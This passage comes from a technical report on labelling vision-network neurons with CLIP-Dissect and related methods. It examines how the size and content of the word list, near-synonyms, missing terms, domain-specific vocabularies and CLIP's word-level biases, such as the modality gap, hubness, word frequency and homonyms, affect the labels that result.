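Theorem 3.1 assumes only that the list is finite and that the probing images are independent samples from the same source. It limits how much worse the chosen word can be than the best word on the list, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen word is right. To guarantee that, Yan and colleagues add two assumptions in a later theorem: the right concept is on the list, and its true fit exceeds every other concept's by some margin $\Delta$. If the errors in estimated fit are all smaller than $\Delta/2$, no other concept can score higher than the right one.

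For accuracy, setting $r = \Delta/2$ in the formula above gives an upper limit on the probability that a wrong concept wins:

$$p \le 2|C| \, e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$$

The limit on the risk rises in proportion to the length of the word list. With 10,000 images and a margin of 0.05, the limit is 0.7% for 1,000 words and 15% for 20,000. With a margin of 0.04, it is 67% for 1,000 words and over 100% for 20,000, so it guarantees nothing for the longer list.

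The concept scores also have to be correct. Yan and colleagues treat a concept as a function that gives the probability that the concept is present in an image. CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP's score for the word as that function. More probing images give a better estimate of how well the neuron fits CLIP's version of the concept, but they don't bring that version closer to what people mean by the word.

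A longer list also gives CLIP more chances to overrate a wrong word, a risk the bound leaves out. Suppose CLIP's errors in judging how well each word fits a neuron are independent and normally distributed. The largest overestimate would be about 3.2 standard deviations among 1,000 words and about 4.0 among 20,000. Adding images reduces sampling error but doesn't reduce these errors. A longer list therefore improves the labels only if the useful words it adds outweigh this risk. In the class-name test they evidently did, at least up to 20,000 words.

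### Near-synonyms

Near-synonyms make the margin very small. Suppose "sofa" and "couch" apply to the same images except for one in a thousand. Their accuracies for any neuron can then differ by at most 0.001, so the margin can't be larger than that. By the formula, a list of 20,000 words would require about 27 million probing images to guarantee that the better of the two is chosen 95% of the time. A longer list is more likely to contain such pairs, and they affect the margin far more than the list's length affects $r$.

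Losing the margin does little harm when either word is a good label. The shortfall is still at most $2r$, so if a neuron for sofas gets the label "couch", that label fits nearly as well as the best one. The harm is mostly to evaluation, because exact accuracy and any measure of how often repeated runs return the same word count the swap as an error. The mpnet cosine penalizes the swap less, which makes it a better measure for long lists.

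Yan and colleagues ran CLIP-Dissect on hidden neurons of a ResNet-50 with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 probing images. One neuron was labelled with the related words "merchandising", "slogan" or "signage", depending on the number of images. Another was labelled "python", "reptiles" or "sculpture". A count of changed labels would treat a change from "python" to "reptiles" the same as a change to "sculpture", although the first only makes the label less specific and the second would mislead a reader about what the neuron does.

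Synonyms also make the union bound too pessimistic. If a user adds 100 copies of a word already on the list, all the copies have the same measured fit and the same error as the original, so they don't make it more likely that a concept wins by chance. But they still add 100 to the number of concepts in the formula. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound ignores relations between concepts and that a tighter one may be possible for particular lists.

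Adding one synonym to the word list barely affects the softmax in SoftWPMI. If one word on a 1,000-word list has a CLIP similarity of 0.30 to an image and the others have 0.20, adding a synonym that also has 0.30 raises the denominator by about 0.3%. Only a large group of related words, like the thousand dog breeds that changed the cow neuron's label, has a noticeable effect.

### Whether the theorem applies to SoftWPMI

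Yan and colleagues name CLIP-Dissect among the methods that satisfy the two conditions of Theorem 3.1. It satisfies them for any single word list. The softmax gives each word a probability on each image, so each word is a fixed function of the image, as the theorem requires.

Adding words to the list changes the softmax probabilities of all the words already on it. The theorem's bounds for 1,000 and 20,000 words therefore apply to two different scores, and the 13% increase between them doesn't measure the penalty for adding words. Comparing the bounds is valid for methods in which the old words keep their scores, such as plain cosine similarity or the SigLIP probabilities in *Linear Explanations*.

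The formula for $r$ also doesn't match how SoftWPMI uses the probing images. In the formula, $r$ shrinks as $n$ grows because an average over more images is more stable. SoftWPMI always uses the 100 images with the highest activations, so going from 10,000 to 50,000 probing images makes those 100 more extreme without adding to their number. This may well improve the label.

Yan and colleagues studied a version of WPMI in which each concept has its own fixed score and the subtracted term averages the concept over the images, whereas CLIP-Dissect averages over the layer's neurons. They found a formula for $r$ hard to derive, so they measured the errors directly. On artificial data the errors fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and most of the measures they tried behaved similarly on ImageNet images. These results make it plausible, but don't prove, that more images help WPMI too. They also don't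 show how the error depends on the word list when the scores themselves depend on the list.

### Pruning the list

A user can restore part of the margin by removing near-synonyms before labelling, for instance by keeping only one word from each group whose CLIP text vectors are almost identical. The similarity cut-off is hard to choose, because one loose enough to merge "sofa" and "couch" might also merge "little blue heron" and "great white heron", which are separate ImageNet classes with separate output neurons. Alternatively, the user can keep the full list and report several words per neuron. Yan and colleagues do this by repeating the labelling on resampled probing images and collecting the most frequent labels into a set.

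Some methods can't work with a long list. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier's predictions with lists of only 150 to 300 concepts, pruned from a general-purpose list. The method searches for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal from an image's vector changes the prediction, and for the smallest sets that are enough to preserve it. The number of possible sets doubles with every added concept. Even the number of pairs grows from 44,850 with 300 concepts to about 200 million with 20,000.

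Near-synonyms cause trouble here for a geometric reason. Ideally, removing one concept sets its similarity to the image's vector to zero and leaves the similarities of all the others alone. Suppose two concepts have text vectors of length one with a cosine of $\rho$ between them, and the first has a similarity of $s$ to the image. The smallest change to the image's vector that removes the first concept and preserves the second then has length (the derivation is the writer's own)

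$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}$$

This is $1.15s$ at a cosine of 0.5 and $7.1s$ at 0.99. Removing "sofa" while keeping "couch" therefore distorts the image's vector far more than removing "sofa" alone, and the distortion itself could change the prediction. Canizales and colleagues note that removing a concept can also alter the strength of others in practice.

The main drawback of a long word list for CLIP-Dissect is computing time. Yan and colleagues timed 100 labellings of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. Once they had computed the activations, the labellings took 65 seconds with Broden's 1,198 concepts and 349 seconds with 20,000 words. They attribute most of the increase to SoftWPMI.

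### Classifier accuracy as a guide to length

Lengthening the word list until a concept-based classifier's accuracy stops improving is an unreliable way to choose the list. Such a classifier scores an image for every concept on the list and then predicts the class from those scores. Its accuracy can be high even when the concepts' names no longer match what it computes.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a classifier that shows how this happens. It uses a matrix $A$ with one column per concept, and each column starts as CLIP's text vector for that concept. For an image row vector $v$ and a class-name row vector $t$, the class's score is $vAA^\top t^\top$. Training aims both to keep the columns close to the original text vectors and to reproduce CLIP's own predictions. A weight $\lambda$ sets the importance of the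 second aim.

They tested several values of $\lambda$ on 100 ImageNet classes, 20 of which the classifier had not seen in training. Their summary measure is the harmonic mean of the accuracies on seen and unseen classes, which is high only if both are high. It was 0.358 at $\lambda = 0.01$, 0.682 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.692 at $\lambda = 100$, compared with 0.693 for CLIP itself. In the examples they show, the top concepts fit the image at $\lambda = 1$ but include unrelated ones at $\lambda = 100$, even though accuracy is slightly higher there.

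If $AA^\top$ is the identity matrix, the class scores are exactly CLIP's own. When the list has at least as many concepts as CLIP's vectors have dimensions, many matrices meet this condition, including some whose columns are unrelated to the names attached to them. Once a classifier that imitates CLIP reproduces CLIP's scores, extra concepts can't improve it further, so its accuracy should level off at CLIP's. This argument is the writer's own, and Ozdemir and colleagues' test varied $\lambda$, not the length of the list.

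Their bird classifier shows that accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of individual concepts. They added the 4,751 phrases they used for ImageNet to their 370 phrases for describing birds. The harmonic mean was 0.465, close to CLIP's 0.474. The explanation for the class "Cardinal" included a red crest on the head, but also "a pack of dholes", a kind of wild dog, which presumably came from the ImageNet list. The classifier adds up thousands of concept scores, so one absurd concept hardly affects its prediction. But CLIP-Dissect gives each neuron a single word, so an absurd word becomes the label if it scores highest.

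## When the right word is not on the list

In Oikarinen and Weng's class-name tests, the word list had its largest effect when it included the correct answers. When they replaced the 20,000 common words with the 1,000 ImageNet class names, the average mpnet cosine rose from 0.5257 to 0.9746, and 95.0% of the output neurons got exactly the right name. They kept the network, the probing images and the scoring method the same.

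So the matching works when the right word is available. Choosing at random would give the right name to about one neuron in 1,000, and many of the names are hard to tell apart, since 118 of the neurons stand for dog breeds and 59 for bird species. Even the wrong labels from the class names are fairly close to the truth, almost as close as an average label from the 20,000 words. If 95% of the labels have a cosine of 1, the other 5% must average about 0.49 to bring the overall figure to 0.9746 (the writer's own calculation).

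The gap of 0.45 between the two lists could arise because the longer list lacks the right names, or because it has them and the program picks something else. To separate these causes, one could find the word on the longer list with the highest mpnet cosine to each class name. The average of those cosines is the best score any method could get with that list, so only the shortfall from that average would be due to bad choices.

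Exact accuracy doesn't reflect gaps in the word list, because it excludes neurons whose correct label is missing. Broden's list lacks 98 of the 365 Places365 class names, so Oikarinen and Weng measured accuracy only on the 267 neurons whose class names were on it. CLIP-Dissect labeled 58% of those correctly. Counting the other 98 neurons as errors would lower the figure to 42%.

The success with class names is weak evidence of similar success with hidden neurons, because nobody has a list of correct labels for them. The class names also suit the output neurons unusually well. Each name is right for one neuron, and the probing images include 50 photographs of every class. A hidden neuron may respond to a texture or to part of an object, and several of its neighbours may respond to nearly the same thing.

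### What a list of common words contains

CLIP-Dissect's default word list is *20k most common words in the English language*. A 10,000-word version ranks words by how often they occur in Google's Trillion Word Corpus, according to a description reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. The documentation of a software package that includes the 20,000-word list names the same source. The corpus consists of text from web pages, so a word's rank depends on how often people write it online, whether or not it names something that can be photographed.

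Hugging Face's *kaggle english word frequency* table apparently holds the same counts. Its most frequent entries include "would", "than", "click", "pm" and the single letters "c", "e", "s" and "x". It lists "services" and "service" separately, and the plural is more common.

Some of these features show up in the labels. The list contains proper names, so a neuron that responds to cars can become "chevrolet". It also contains inflected forms, and Oikarinen and Weng report neurons labelled "buses", "kayaking" and "graduating". The inflected forms do little harm, because a reader can see that "buses" means a bus neuron. "Chevrolet" is a worse label, since it suggests the neuron distinguishes between makes of car.

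The omissions are more serious. Every entry is a single word, so "sea lion" and "little blue heron" can't appear on the list however long it gets. Technical terms are rare on ordinary web pages, so a list ranked by frequency would have to grow far beyond 20,000 words to include many of them.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, ran CLIP-Dissect with the 20,000 words alongside their own method, which isn't limited to a list. These are some of the neurons for which the two methods disagreed:

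| LINE's label | CLIP-Dissect's label |
|---|---|
| weimaraner | dogs |
| suspension bridge | bridging |
| sea lion | juvenile |
| ptarmigan | juvenile |
| american coot | juvenile |

The table shows that a list of single words can produce imprecise labels for animals, though LINE's labels aren't necessarily right either. A weimaraner is a breed of dog, so "dogs" is correct but vague. "Juvenile" doesn't name an animal, and CLIP probably matches it to these pictures because people often write it under photographs of young wildlife.

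### What wins in place of a missing word

The weimaraner neuron, whose exact name was missing from the list, got a broader word. SoftWPMI doesn't always choose a broader word in such cases, because it penalises words that fit many neurons in the layer. The following example is the writer's own calculation with the default settings.

Suppose a user labels the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet network with a list that lacks "husky". "Dog" has CLIP similarity 0.30 to the top-activating images of all 118 dog neurons and 0.20 to those of the other neurons, so its score for the husky neuron can't exceed $\log(1000/118)$, or about 2.1. "Sled" has similarity slightly above 0.20 to the husky neuron's top images and 0.20 to those of the other 999 neurons, so its score for the husky neuron can't exceed $\log 1000$, or about 6.9.

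With a list of 1,000 words, "sled" is chosen over "dog" once its similarity to the husky pictures reaches about 0.23, even though "dog" fits them far better. With 20,000 words, "sled" needs a similarity of about 0.29. The longer list shrinks all the differences in fit, which also shrinks the penalty on "dog". When the right word is missing, a short list is therefore more likely than a long one to give a narrow wrong label instead of a broad correct one.

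### LINE: a language model extends the list

LINE uses a language model to add words while it is labelling a neuron. It works in five steps:

1. The program starts with the 1,000 ImageNet class names and measures the neuron's average activation on 50 photographs of each class. The five names with the highest averages go on a scoreboard, together with five random ones.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new label of one to three words.
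3. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, makes five pictures of the proposed label.
4. The pictures go through the network under study. The neuron's average activation on them is the label's score, which goes on the scoreboard. (The program also scores the ten starting names in this way, so that all the scores are comparable.)
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model proposes one more label that sums up the best three. The label with the highest score wins.

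CLIP similarity plays no part in the choice. LINE therefore differs from CLIP-Dissect in both how it scores words and which words it considers, so comparing the two methods can't isolate the effect of the list. The starting lists also differed. An earlier benchmark had added ImageNet and Places365 class names to CLIP-Dissect's list. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed them because they improved CLIP-Dissect's results, although LINE starts from the ImageNet names.

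The cleaner comparison is between LINE's starting names and the labels it adds. Zaigrajew and colleagues labelled 100 neurons in each of six networks. On average, a new label ranked first for 25% of the neurons, and the highest share they report is 44%. An ImageNet class name remained the top label for the rest, although two of the networks were trained on Places365 and one on a dataset that isn't public.

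When they also cut the starting list to a random 10% of its names, the share of new labels rose to as much as 58%. AUC, the probability that a picture generated from the label activates the neuron more than a random photograph does, fell by at most 0.06. They take this as a sign of robustness but also say AUC often reaches its maximum. A second measure, which compares the average activations on the two kinds of picture, fell by 21% to 34%, so the language model only partly makes up for a poor starting list.

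The 25% figure probably overstates how often the right word was missing. A new label beats the best old one whenever its five generated pictures activate the neuron slightly more, and the language model has eleven chances to produce such a label. A new label can therefore win by chance, or because it is a synonym whose pictures activate the neuron slightly more. On real photographs, the correlation between the neurons' activations and a CLIP-like model's scores for their labels was only about 4% higher than with the best starting names.

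### Pool tables and graduation gowns

Neuron 1255 in a ResNet-50 trained on Places365 shows how the search can succeed. The best starting names were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the first round, the language model repeated "parallel bars", which was already on the scoreboard. In the second, it proposed "flat surface", which scored 0.11. In the third, it identified exercise equipment and weights as common to the top names and proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, far above any later proposal. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

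ImageNet has classes for weightlifting equipment but not for weightlifting itself, so no method restricted to its class names could have found the label "weightlifting". But that label doesn't explain why pool tables activate the neuron more than dumbbells do. The neuron may respond to both subjects. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that once a proposal scores well, the language model keeps proposing labels on the same subject and neglects other things that activate the neuron.

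The search failed on a neuron that another ResNet-50 uses to recognise bathing caps. The Salient ImageNet data set classifies the feature this neuron detects as spurious, meaning that it tends to appear with bathing caps but isn't part of them. LINE's final label was "graduation attire", and its pictures activated the neuron less than those from DiffExplainer, a method that adjusts the generator's text input directly to raise the activation. Zaigrajew and colleagues blame the starting list, because the ImageNet names on it had nothing to do with the feature. They add that the feature is hard to describe in any case.

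The weightlifting search began with "dumbbell" and "barbell", from which "weightlifting" is easy to infer. The graduation search had no useful starting point, and the correct label is still unknown. A reader who sees only the final labels can't tell which search succeeded, since "graduation attire" sounds as plausible as "weightlifting". Starting from object names could also make neurons in early layers harder to label, since many of them respond to colours and textures.

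### A missing word and a word CLIP can't match

Adding the right word helps only if CLIP gives it a higher similarity to pictures that show the thing than to other pictures. Suppose CLIP knows so little about a term that it gives the term the same similarity $s$ to every image. With hard weights and $\lambda = 1$, the word's score for neuron $k$ is then (the derivation is the writer's own)

$$-\sum_{x_i \in B_k} \log Z_i \; - \; \log\left(\frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{j \in C} \prod_{x_i \in B_j} \frac{1}{Z_i}\right)$$

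The similarity $s$ cancels out. If the denominators $Z_i$ are also about the same for every image, the score is close to zero. The term then scores lower than any word that fits this neuron even slightly better than it fits the rest of the layer, and the neuron gets the same wrong label it would get if the term weren't on the list.

A user can test whether CLIP can match a missing term by comparing the term's CLIP similarity to a few images known to show the thing and to a few similar images that don't. If the similarity is clearly higher for the first group, CLIP can match the term, and adding it to the list may fix the label. If the similarities are about equal, the user needs a different wording or a different CLIP model. A plain description may work where a technical term doesn't, because its words probably appeared more often in CLIP's training data.

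The program can also miss a good label that is on the list. Bouanani and colleagues show a neuron in a ResNet-101 that responds to natural scenes with several trees. They added "natural forest setting" to the list, and pictures generated from this phrase activated the neuron at 25% of its maximum. CLIP-Dissect still chose "dolmen", a prehistoric stone tomb, although pictures generated from that word activated the neuron at only 2%. Bouanani and colleagues picked this example to show the strengths of their own method, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

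### Stars, lungs and skin

Specialised images can cause problems with both the word list and CLIP. Oikarinen and Weng warn about astronomical images, where a list of astronomical terms wouldn't be enough if CLIP can't match the terms to the pictures. They suggest replacing CLIP with a similar model trained on images from the field.

Srinivas and colleagues, who developed SAND, labelled the neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on chest X-rays. Their word list included the names of diseases and other findings from several X-ray collections, and "No findings" for normal X-rays. They also used GPT-3.5 to generate short radiological descriptions of 14 disease classes, such as "volume loss" and "crowded vessels" for atelectasis, a collapse of part or all of a lung. They gave every phrase to the text encoder in the form "a chest x-ray containing ...".

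Some of the labels fit what the network does well. Two hidden neurons labelled "Enlarged heart silhouette" strongly activate the output neuron for cardiomegaly, the medical term for an enlarged heart. Others make less sense. One of the neurons that strongly activate the output for atelectasis has a label about abdominal contents in the chest.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions from the names of the diseases. If the 14 diseases had equally many phrases, a label picked at random would match the right disease about 7% of the time. The list is also almost entirely medical findings, so a neuron that responds to a pacemaker or to lettering on the film would usually be labeled as a finding. A doctor reading the labels might not notice that the network was relying on the pacemaker or the lettering.

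Bouanani and colleagues changed the CLIP model as well as the list. They studied neurons of a sparse autoencoder built on WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions, and used the same model to match images with labels. The probing images came from ISIC 2019, a dataset of about 25,000 close-up photographs of skin. The first list contained only the dataset's eight diagnoses. They then had GPT-5.2 write more labels, because the general image-and-text models they had used before gave generic, non-medical ones.

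GPT-5.2 wrote one set of labels from each neuron's top-activating images alone and a second set after also seeing similar images with low activation, which should help it find what sets the top images apart. The table gives the results for CLIP-Dissect on 64 neurons. The score is the correlation between a neuron's activations and its label's fit to each image, as measured by DermLIP, another model for skin images.

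| List | Correlation | Neurons with a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Eight diagnoses | 0.215 | – |
| Diagnoses and labels from top images | 0.228 | 55 |
| Diagnoses and labels from both kinds of image | 0.229 | 57 |

Nearly all the labels changed, but the average correlation rose by less than its standard error of about 0.02. The new labels may be no better than the diagnoses, or DermLIP may be inaccurate on phrases of this kind, so that the measure misses a real improvement. The benefit also depends on the labelling method. The correlation rose from 0.167 to 0.253 with a moderate version of their own method, which subtracts what the two kinds of image have in common, but fell from 0.183 to 0.160 with SemanticLens after they added the first set of labels.

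An average can hide the benefit of new labels for a single neuron. For example, one neuron's top images all contain hair. With only eight diagnoses to choose from, every method has to name this neuron after a disease. With the first set of new labels, all the methods chose "hair shafts present", which is a useful warning if the network uses hair as a clue to the diagnosis. The second set included "dense scalp hairs", but CLIP-Dissect gave the neuron an unrelated label.

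### Words missing from the network's training

The word list can also contain words that the network under study never saw during training. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2025) applied CLIP-Dissect to CVCL, a network trained on about 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed adult utterances from a camera worn by one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. CVCL learned to match frames with utterances in much the same way as CLIP, so its text encoder can handle only words that the adults said.

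Ke and colleagues combined this vocabulary with 30,000 common English words and the class names of a test collection, for a total of 30,427 words without duplicates. The test collection shows single objects from 200 classes on a white background. CLIP-Dissect labelled one neuron "rug", a word that never occurs in the transcripts. The word came from the list and CLIP connected it to the pictures, so CVCL contributed only the neuron's activations.

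The label alone doesn't prove that the neuron detects rugs, so Ke and colleagues tested the labels. For each class name assigned to a neuron, they showed the network four images, one of them from that class, and picked the image that activated the neuron most. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. This method was right 76.8% of the time for classes whose names were missing from the child's transcripts, and 79.5% of the time for classes whose names occurred there. For the classes in the transcripts, CVCL's own matching of words to images was right 36.2% of the time.

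These results make it likely that many of the neurons respond to what their labels name, but they aren't a fully independent check, because the labels were chosen partly using images from the same collection. A second network, trained on the same child's video without any text, did equally well, at 78.0% for the classes outside the transcripts. Evidently the visual training alone was enough, and the words only provided names for what the network had learned.

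Ke and colleagues also labelled a version of CVCL with random weights in its convolutional layers. About 28% of the 200 class names were assigned to its neurons, compared with slightly less than half for the trained network. A large part of the trained network's coverage could therefore come from the list and the matching alone. Users can run the same control on a new list. If the random network gets almost as many convincing labels as the trained one, the labels are weak evidence of what training produced.

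### What each remedy leaves to the user

**A task-specific list** gives the user the most control. It takes little effort to make, can include technical terms and phrases, and keeps out words such as "click". But it can confirm only what the user already suspects, so someone who lists eight diagnoses will find neurons for diagnoses. The list should therefore also include things the user hopes not to find, such as hair, rulers or lettering, and general words for colours, shapes and materials.

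**A list taken from captions** depends less on the user's guesses. Srinivas and colleagues collected more than 190,000 words and phrases of up to four words from product descriptions and photo captions. Their list includes multi-word names that frequency lists lack, but it favours things that people sell or photograph. Its length also raises the risk of an overrated word. Concept Induction, which starts from annotated images, uses a hierarchy of about two million classes.

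**A list written by a language model** depends on what the model receives. If it gets only the class names, as GPT-3.5 did for the chest X-rays, it lists what should matter for each class. The list then reflects the user's expectations, through the choice of classes, and textbook knowledge about those classes. If the model gets the neuron's top-activating images, it can suggest things nobody expected, such as the hair.

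Bouanani and colleagues also tested the second approach on everyday photographs. They started with the roughly 21,000 class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, and had an image-and-text model propose three more labels for each neuron. Across 800 neurons from four networks, CLIP-Dissect chose a new label for 21% when the model received only top-activating images, and for 35% when it also received similar images with low activation. Generated pictures of the chosen labels activated the neurons at an average of 38.5% of their maximum with the original list, and 41.5% and 42.5% with the two extended lists (totals and averages calculated for this report). The improvement is modest, and in one of the four networks the second extended list did no better than the original.

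**Generated descriptions**, such as those from MILAN, Describe-and-Dissect and LINE, leave the least for the user to decide in advance, but whoever writes the instructions still influences the labels. LINE's prompt specifies one to three words that generalise or combine the best labels so far (its worked examples lead from a ladybug and dice to "polka dots"), so a neuron that needs a longer description won't get one. LINE's image generator must also be able to draw the concept, which Zaigrajew and colleagues expect to be a problem for medical and satellite images. Generating the pictures takes 88% of LINE's computing time, so labelling a whole network takes far longer than it does with CLIP-Dissect.

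For everyday photographs, a mixed list of class names, common nouns and words for materials and textures is a sensible first choice, with generated labels added for the neurons that matter most. In a specialised field, the first step is to check whether the CLIP model can match the field's terms to its images, because no list will help if it can't.

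## Biases that attach to single words

CLIP can match a word to the right pictures and still rate it too high or too low on nearly every picture. This is a word-level bias, an error that stays the same from image to image. For example, the similarity of "vintage" might be 0.05 too high on all the probing images. A labelling method that simply chose the word with the highest similarity would then label many neurons "vintage" that have nothing to do with old things.

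Several properties of CLIP could produce such errors. Its image vectors lie apart from its text vectors, some vectors lie close to very many others, some words were far more common than others in the training captions, and many words have two meanings. The papers discussed here that measured these properties tested CLIP as a classifier or a search engine, and none measured the effect on neuron labels. The predictions about labels below come from the scoring formulas and are untested. The derivations and worked examples are the writer's own.

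### The gap between images and words

CLIP places images and texts in different parts of the same space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this with 5,000 captioned photographs from the standard MS COCO dataset. The centres of the image and caption vectors were 0.82 apart, a large distance for vectors of length one. They named this separation the modality gap. The vectors within each group were close together, with an average cosine of 0.47 between two photographs and 0.51 between two captions.

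These numbers also say something about mismatched pairs. With $\mu_I$ for the centre of the images and $\mu_T$ for the centre of the texts, the average cosine between a photograph and a caption picked at random is

$$\mu_I \cdot \mu_T = \frac{\|\mu_I\|^2 + \|\mu_T\|^2 - \|\mu_I - \mu_T\|^2}{2} \approx \frac{0.47 + 0.51 - 0.82^2}{2} \approx 0.15$$

This assumes all three measurements used the same vectors. Even a caption unrelated to a photograph therefore has a clearly positive similarity to it, which helps explain why the columns of CLIP-Dissect's matrix $P$ are so flat.

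Researchers disagree about what causes the gap. Liang and colleagues traced it to the random starting weights, which put each network's vectors into its own narrow cone, and argued that training then keeps the cones apart. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, found that a gap appears even when training starts without one. They attribute it to captions containing much less information than the pictures they describe. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other possible causes, including too little training and mismatched pairs. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) reviews this work and concludes that the gap is an inherent feature of models trained in this way.

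For neuron labels, the form of the gap matters more than its cause. Write each image vector as the images' centre plus a deviation, $I_i = \mu_I + u_i$, and each word vector as the words' centre plus a deviation, $T_m = \mu_T + v_m$. The similarity then has four parts:

$$P_{i,m} = \mu_I \cdot \mu_T + u_i \cdot \mu_T + \mu_I \cdot v_m + u_i \cdot v_m$$

| Part | Varies with | What removes it in WPMI |
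|---|---|---|
| $\mu_I \cdot \mu_T$ | nothing | the softmax over words |
| $u_i \cdot \mu_T$ | the image | the softmax over words |
| $\mu_I \cdot v_m$ | the word | the subtracted average over the layer |
| $u_i \cdot v_m$ | both | nothing |

The softmax compares words on a single image, so anything that raises every word's score equally on that image multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor and cancels. The distance between the two centres affects only the parts that the softmax removes and the part that is constant for each word.

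Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, explicitly remove the first three parts. They describe an image as a sum of words with positive weights. The gap would prevent this, so they subtract the average image vector from every image vector and the average word vector from every word vector, then rescale the results to length one.

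However, Schrodi and colleagues report that closing the gap by shifting the two groups of vectors together raises the average similarity but does not improve CLIP's performance. One reason they give is that the vectors are arranged differently within each group. For a CLIP model and 100 ImageNet classes at a time, they ranked each class's neighbours once by image vectors and once by text vectors. About half of all pairs of neighbours came in the opposite order, which is what two unrelated rankings would give. Differences of this kind belong to the fourth part, so subtracting averages cannot remove them.

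### Words that lie close to many images

A word's average similarity to the probing images is exactly $\mu_I \cdot T_m$, so a word whose vector points towards the centre of the images scores high on average, whether or not it describes them well. Research on search engines calls an item like this, which is among the nearest neighbours of a great many queries, a hub. *Cross Modal Retrieval with Querybank Normalisation* (2021) found hubs in several systems that search for videos by text, where a few videos came up extremely often and others never did. *NeighborRetr* (2025) found that many pictures almost never appeared among the 15 nearest neighbours of text queries in unmodified CLIP.

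Those hubs are pictures and videos, while a labelling program searches among words. We can only infer that some words are hubs too, although the geometry is the same in both directions. Wang, Jian and Xue (2023) prove in *Balance Act* that a vector near the centre of its own group has a smaller average distance to the rest of that group, and they argue that it will also be a hub for the other group. This can only be a tendency because the two groups have separate centres, so a word farther from the centre of the words can be closer to the centre of the images.

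Their remedy closely resembles WPMI. It divides an item's exponentiated similarity to the query by the sum of its exponentiated similarities to a bank of stored queries, and does the same with a bank of stored items. An item that is similar to everything has a large sum, so it loses its advantage. WPMI's subtracted term has the same effect, with the layer's neurons as the bank. In one test of their remedy, a video search model called X-CLIP ranked the right video first for 46.3% of the text queries without it and 48.8% with it.

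### Common words and rare words

A word's frequency in CLIP's training captions could affect its score, because CLIP might rate common words too high for all images or represent rare words poorly.

Allingham, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling*, came across the first effect while looking for good prompt templates, which are sentences such as "A photo of a ..." that users complete with a class name. They first rated each template by how high the resulting similarities were. Templates containing "person" ranked near the top for ImageNet and SUN397, a collection of scenes, though the classes in both have nothing to do with people. Words such as "man", "woman" and "kids" are among the 100 most frequent in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, so frequency was a plausible explanation.

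Across words, the correlation between frequency in LAION-400M and average similarity to ImageNet pictures was only 0.09, so frequency explains less than 1% of the variation. After Allingham and colleagues subtracted each word's average similarity to 20,000 LAION images, the correlation fell to −0.03. This is the closest to a direct test of the idea behind WPMI's subtraction, although it used a classifier's similarities, not neuron labels. Word-level biases could still be large, because frequency is only one possible cause of them.

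The evidence for the second effect is stronger, though disputed. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections and counted how many training pairs contained each concept in both the caption and the picture. CLIP's accuracy on a concept rose linearly with the logarithm of this count, so each tenfold increase in examples produced the same gain. The trend remained in a model trained without the 50 million images most similar to the test images. Most concepts are rare, and Udandarao and colleagues conclude that CLIP does not learn the rare ones properly.

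*What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that a class's frequency correlates only weakly with CLIP's accuracy on it, and that CLIP has good accuracy on some rare classes. This is compatible with the trend Udandarao and colleagues found, because they averaged accuracy over groups of concepts with similar frequency, which makes a trend clearer but hides the differences within each group. Rare words are therefore worth checking, but CLIP may still be able to match them.

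CLIP's preferences among class names may depend more on resemblance between classes than on frequency. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) shows that CLIP predicts some ImageNet classes far more often than others. The classes it predicts least usually look very much like another class, and the paper attributes the imbalance mainly to confusion between such similar classes.

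### Words with two senses

CLIP gives a word one vector, however many meanings the word has. *Visual Word Sense Disambiguation with CLIP through Dual-Channel Text Prompting* (Bhattacharya, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) tests whether CLIP can match an ambiguous word with a little context, such as "bank erosion", to the one picture out of ten that shows the right sense. CLIP picked the right picture in 58.1% of cases. Averaging over several prompts and synonyms, and over several altered versions of each picture, raised this to 62.2%. Adding dictionary definitions tended to blur the meaning. The words on CLIP-Dissect's list come without any context, so CLIP has even less information about which sense is meant.

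Image generators sometimes draw two senses of an ambiguous word in the same picture. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) counted how often this happened in pictures generated from a single homonym. Both senses appeared in 12.8% of the pictures for "pot" and in none for "plant". The rate was below 3% for most of the words from "pen" to "quiver" on its list. These results suggest that blending depends strongly on the word, but they come from image generators and don't measure blending in CLIP's similarities.

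The error of a blended word depends on the picture, and it remains in the fourth part of the similarity. For example, "crane" may fit pictures of machines a little worse than "construction crane" would, but fit pictures of birds much better.

The subtracted term can even make matters worse. Suppose SoftWPMI, with its default settings and a list of 1,000 words, labels the 1,000 output neurons of an ImageNet network. Two of these neurons are for cranes, one for the bird and one for the machine. "Crane" has similarity 0.30 to the top images of both, "scaffolding" has 0.27 to those of the machine neuron only, and all other similarities are 0.20. The machine neuron is then labeled "scaffolding", which scores 6.6 against 6.2 for "crane", because SoftWPMI subtracts more from a word that fits two neurons. Even if the label were "crane", a reader would still need the pictures to know which sense it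 had.

### How WPMI cancels an offset

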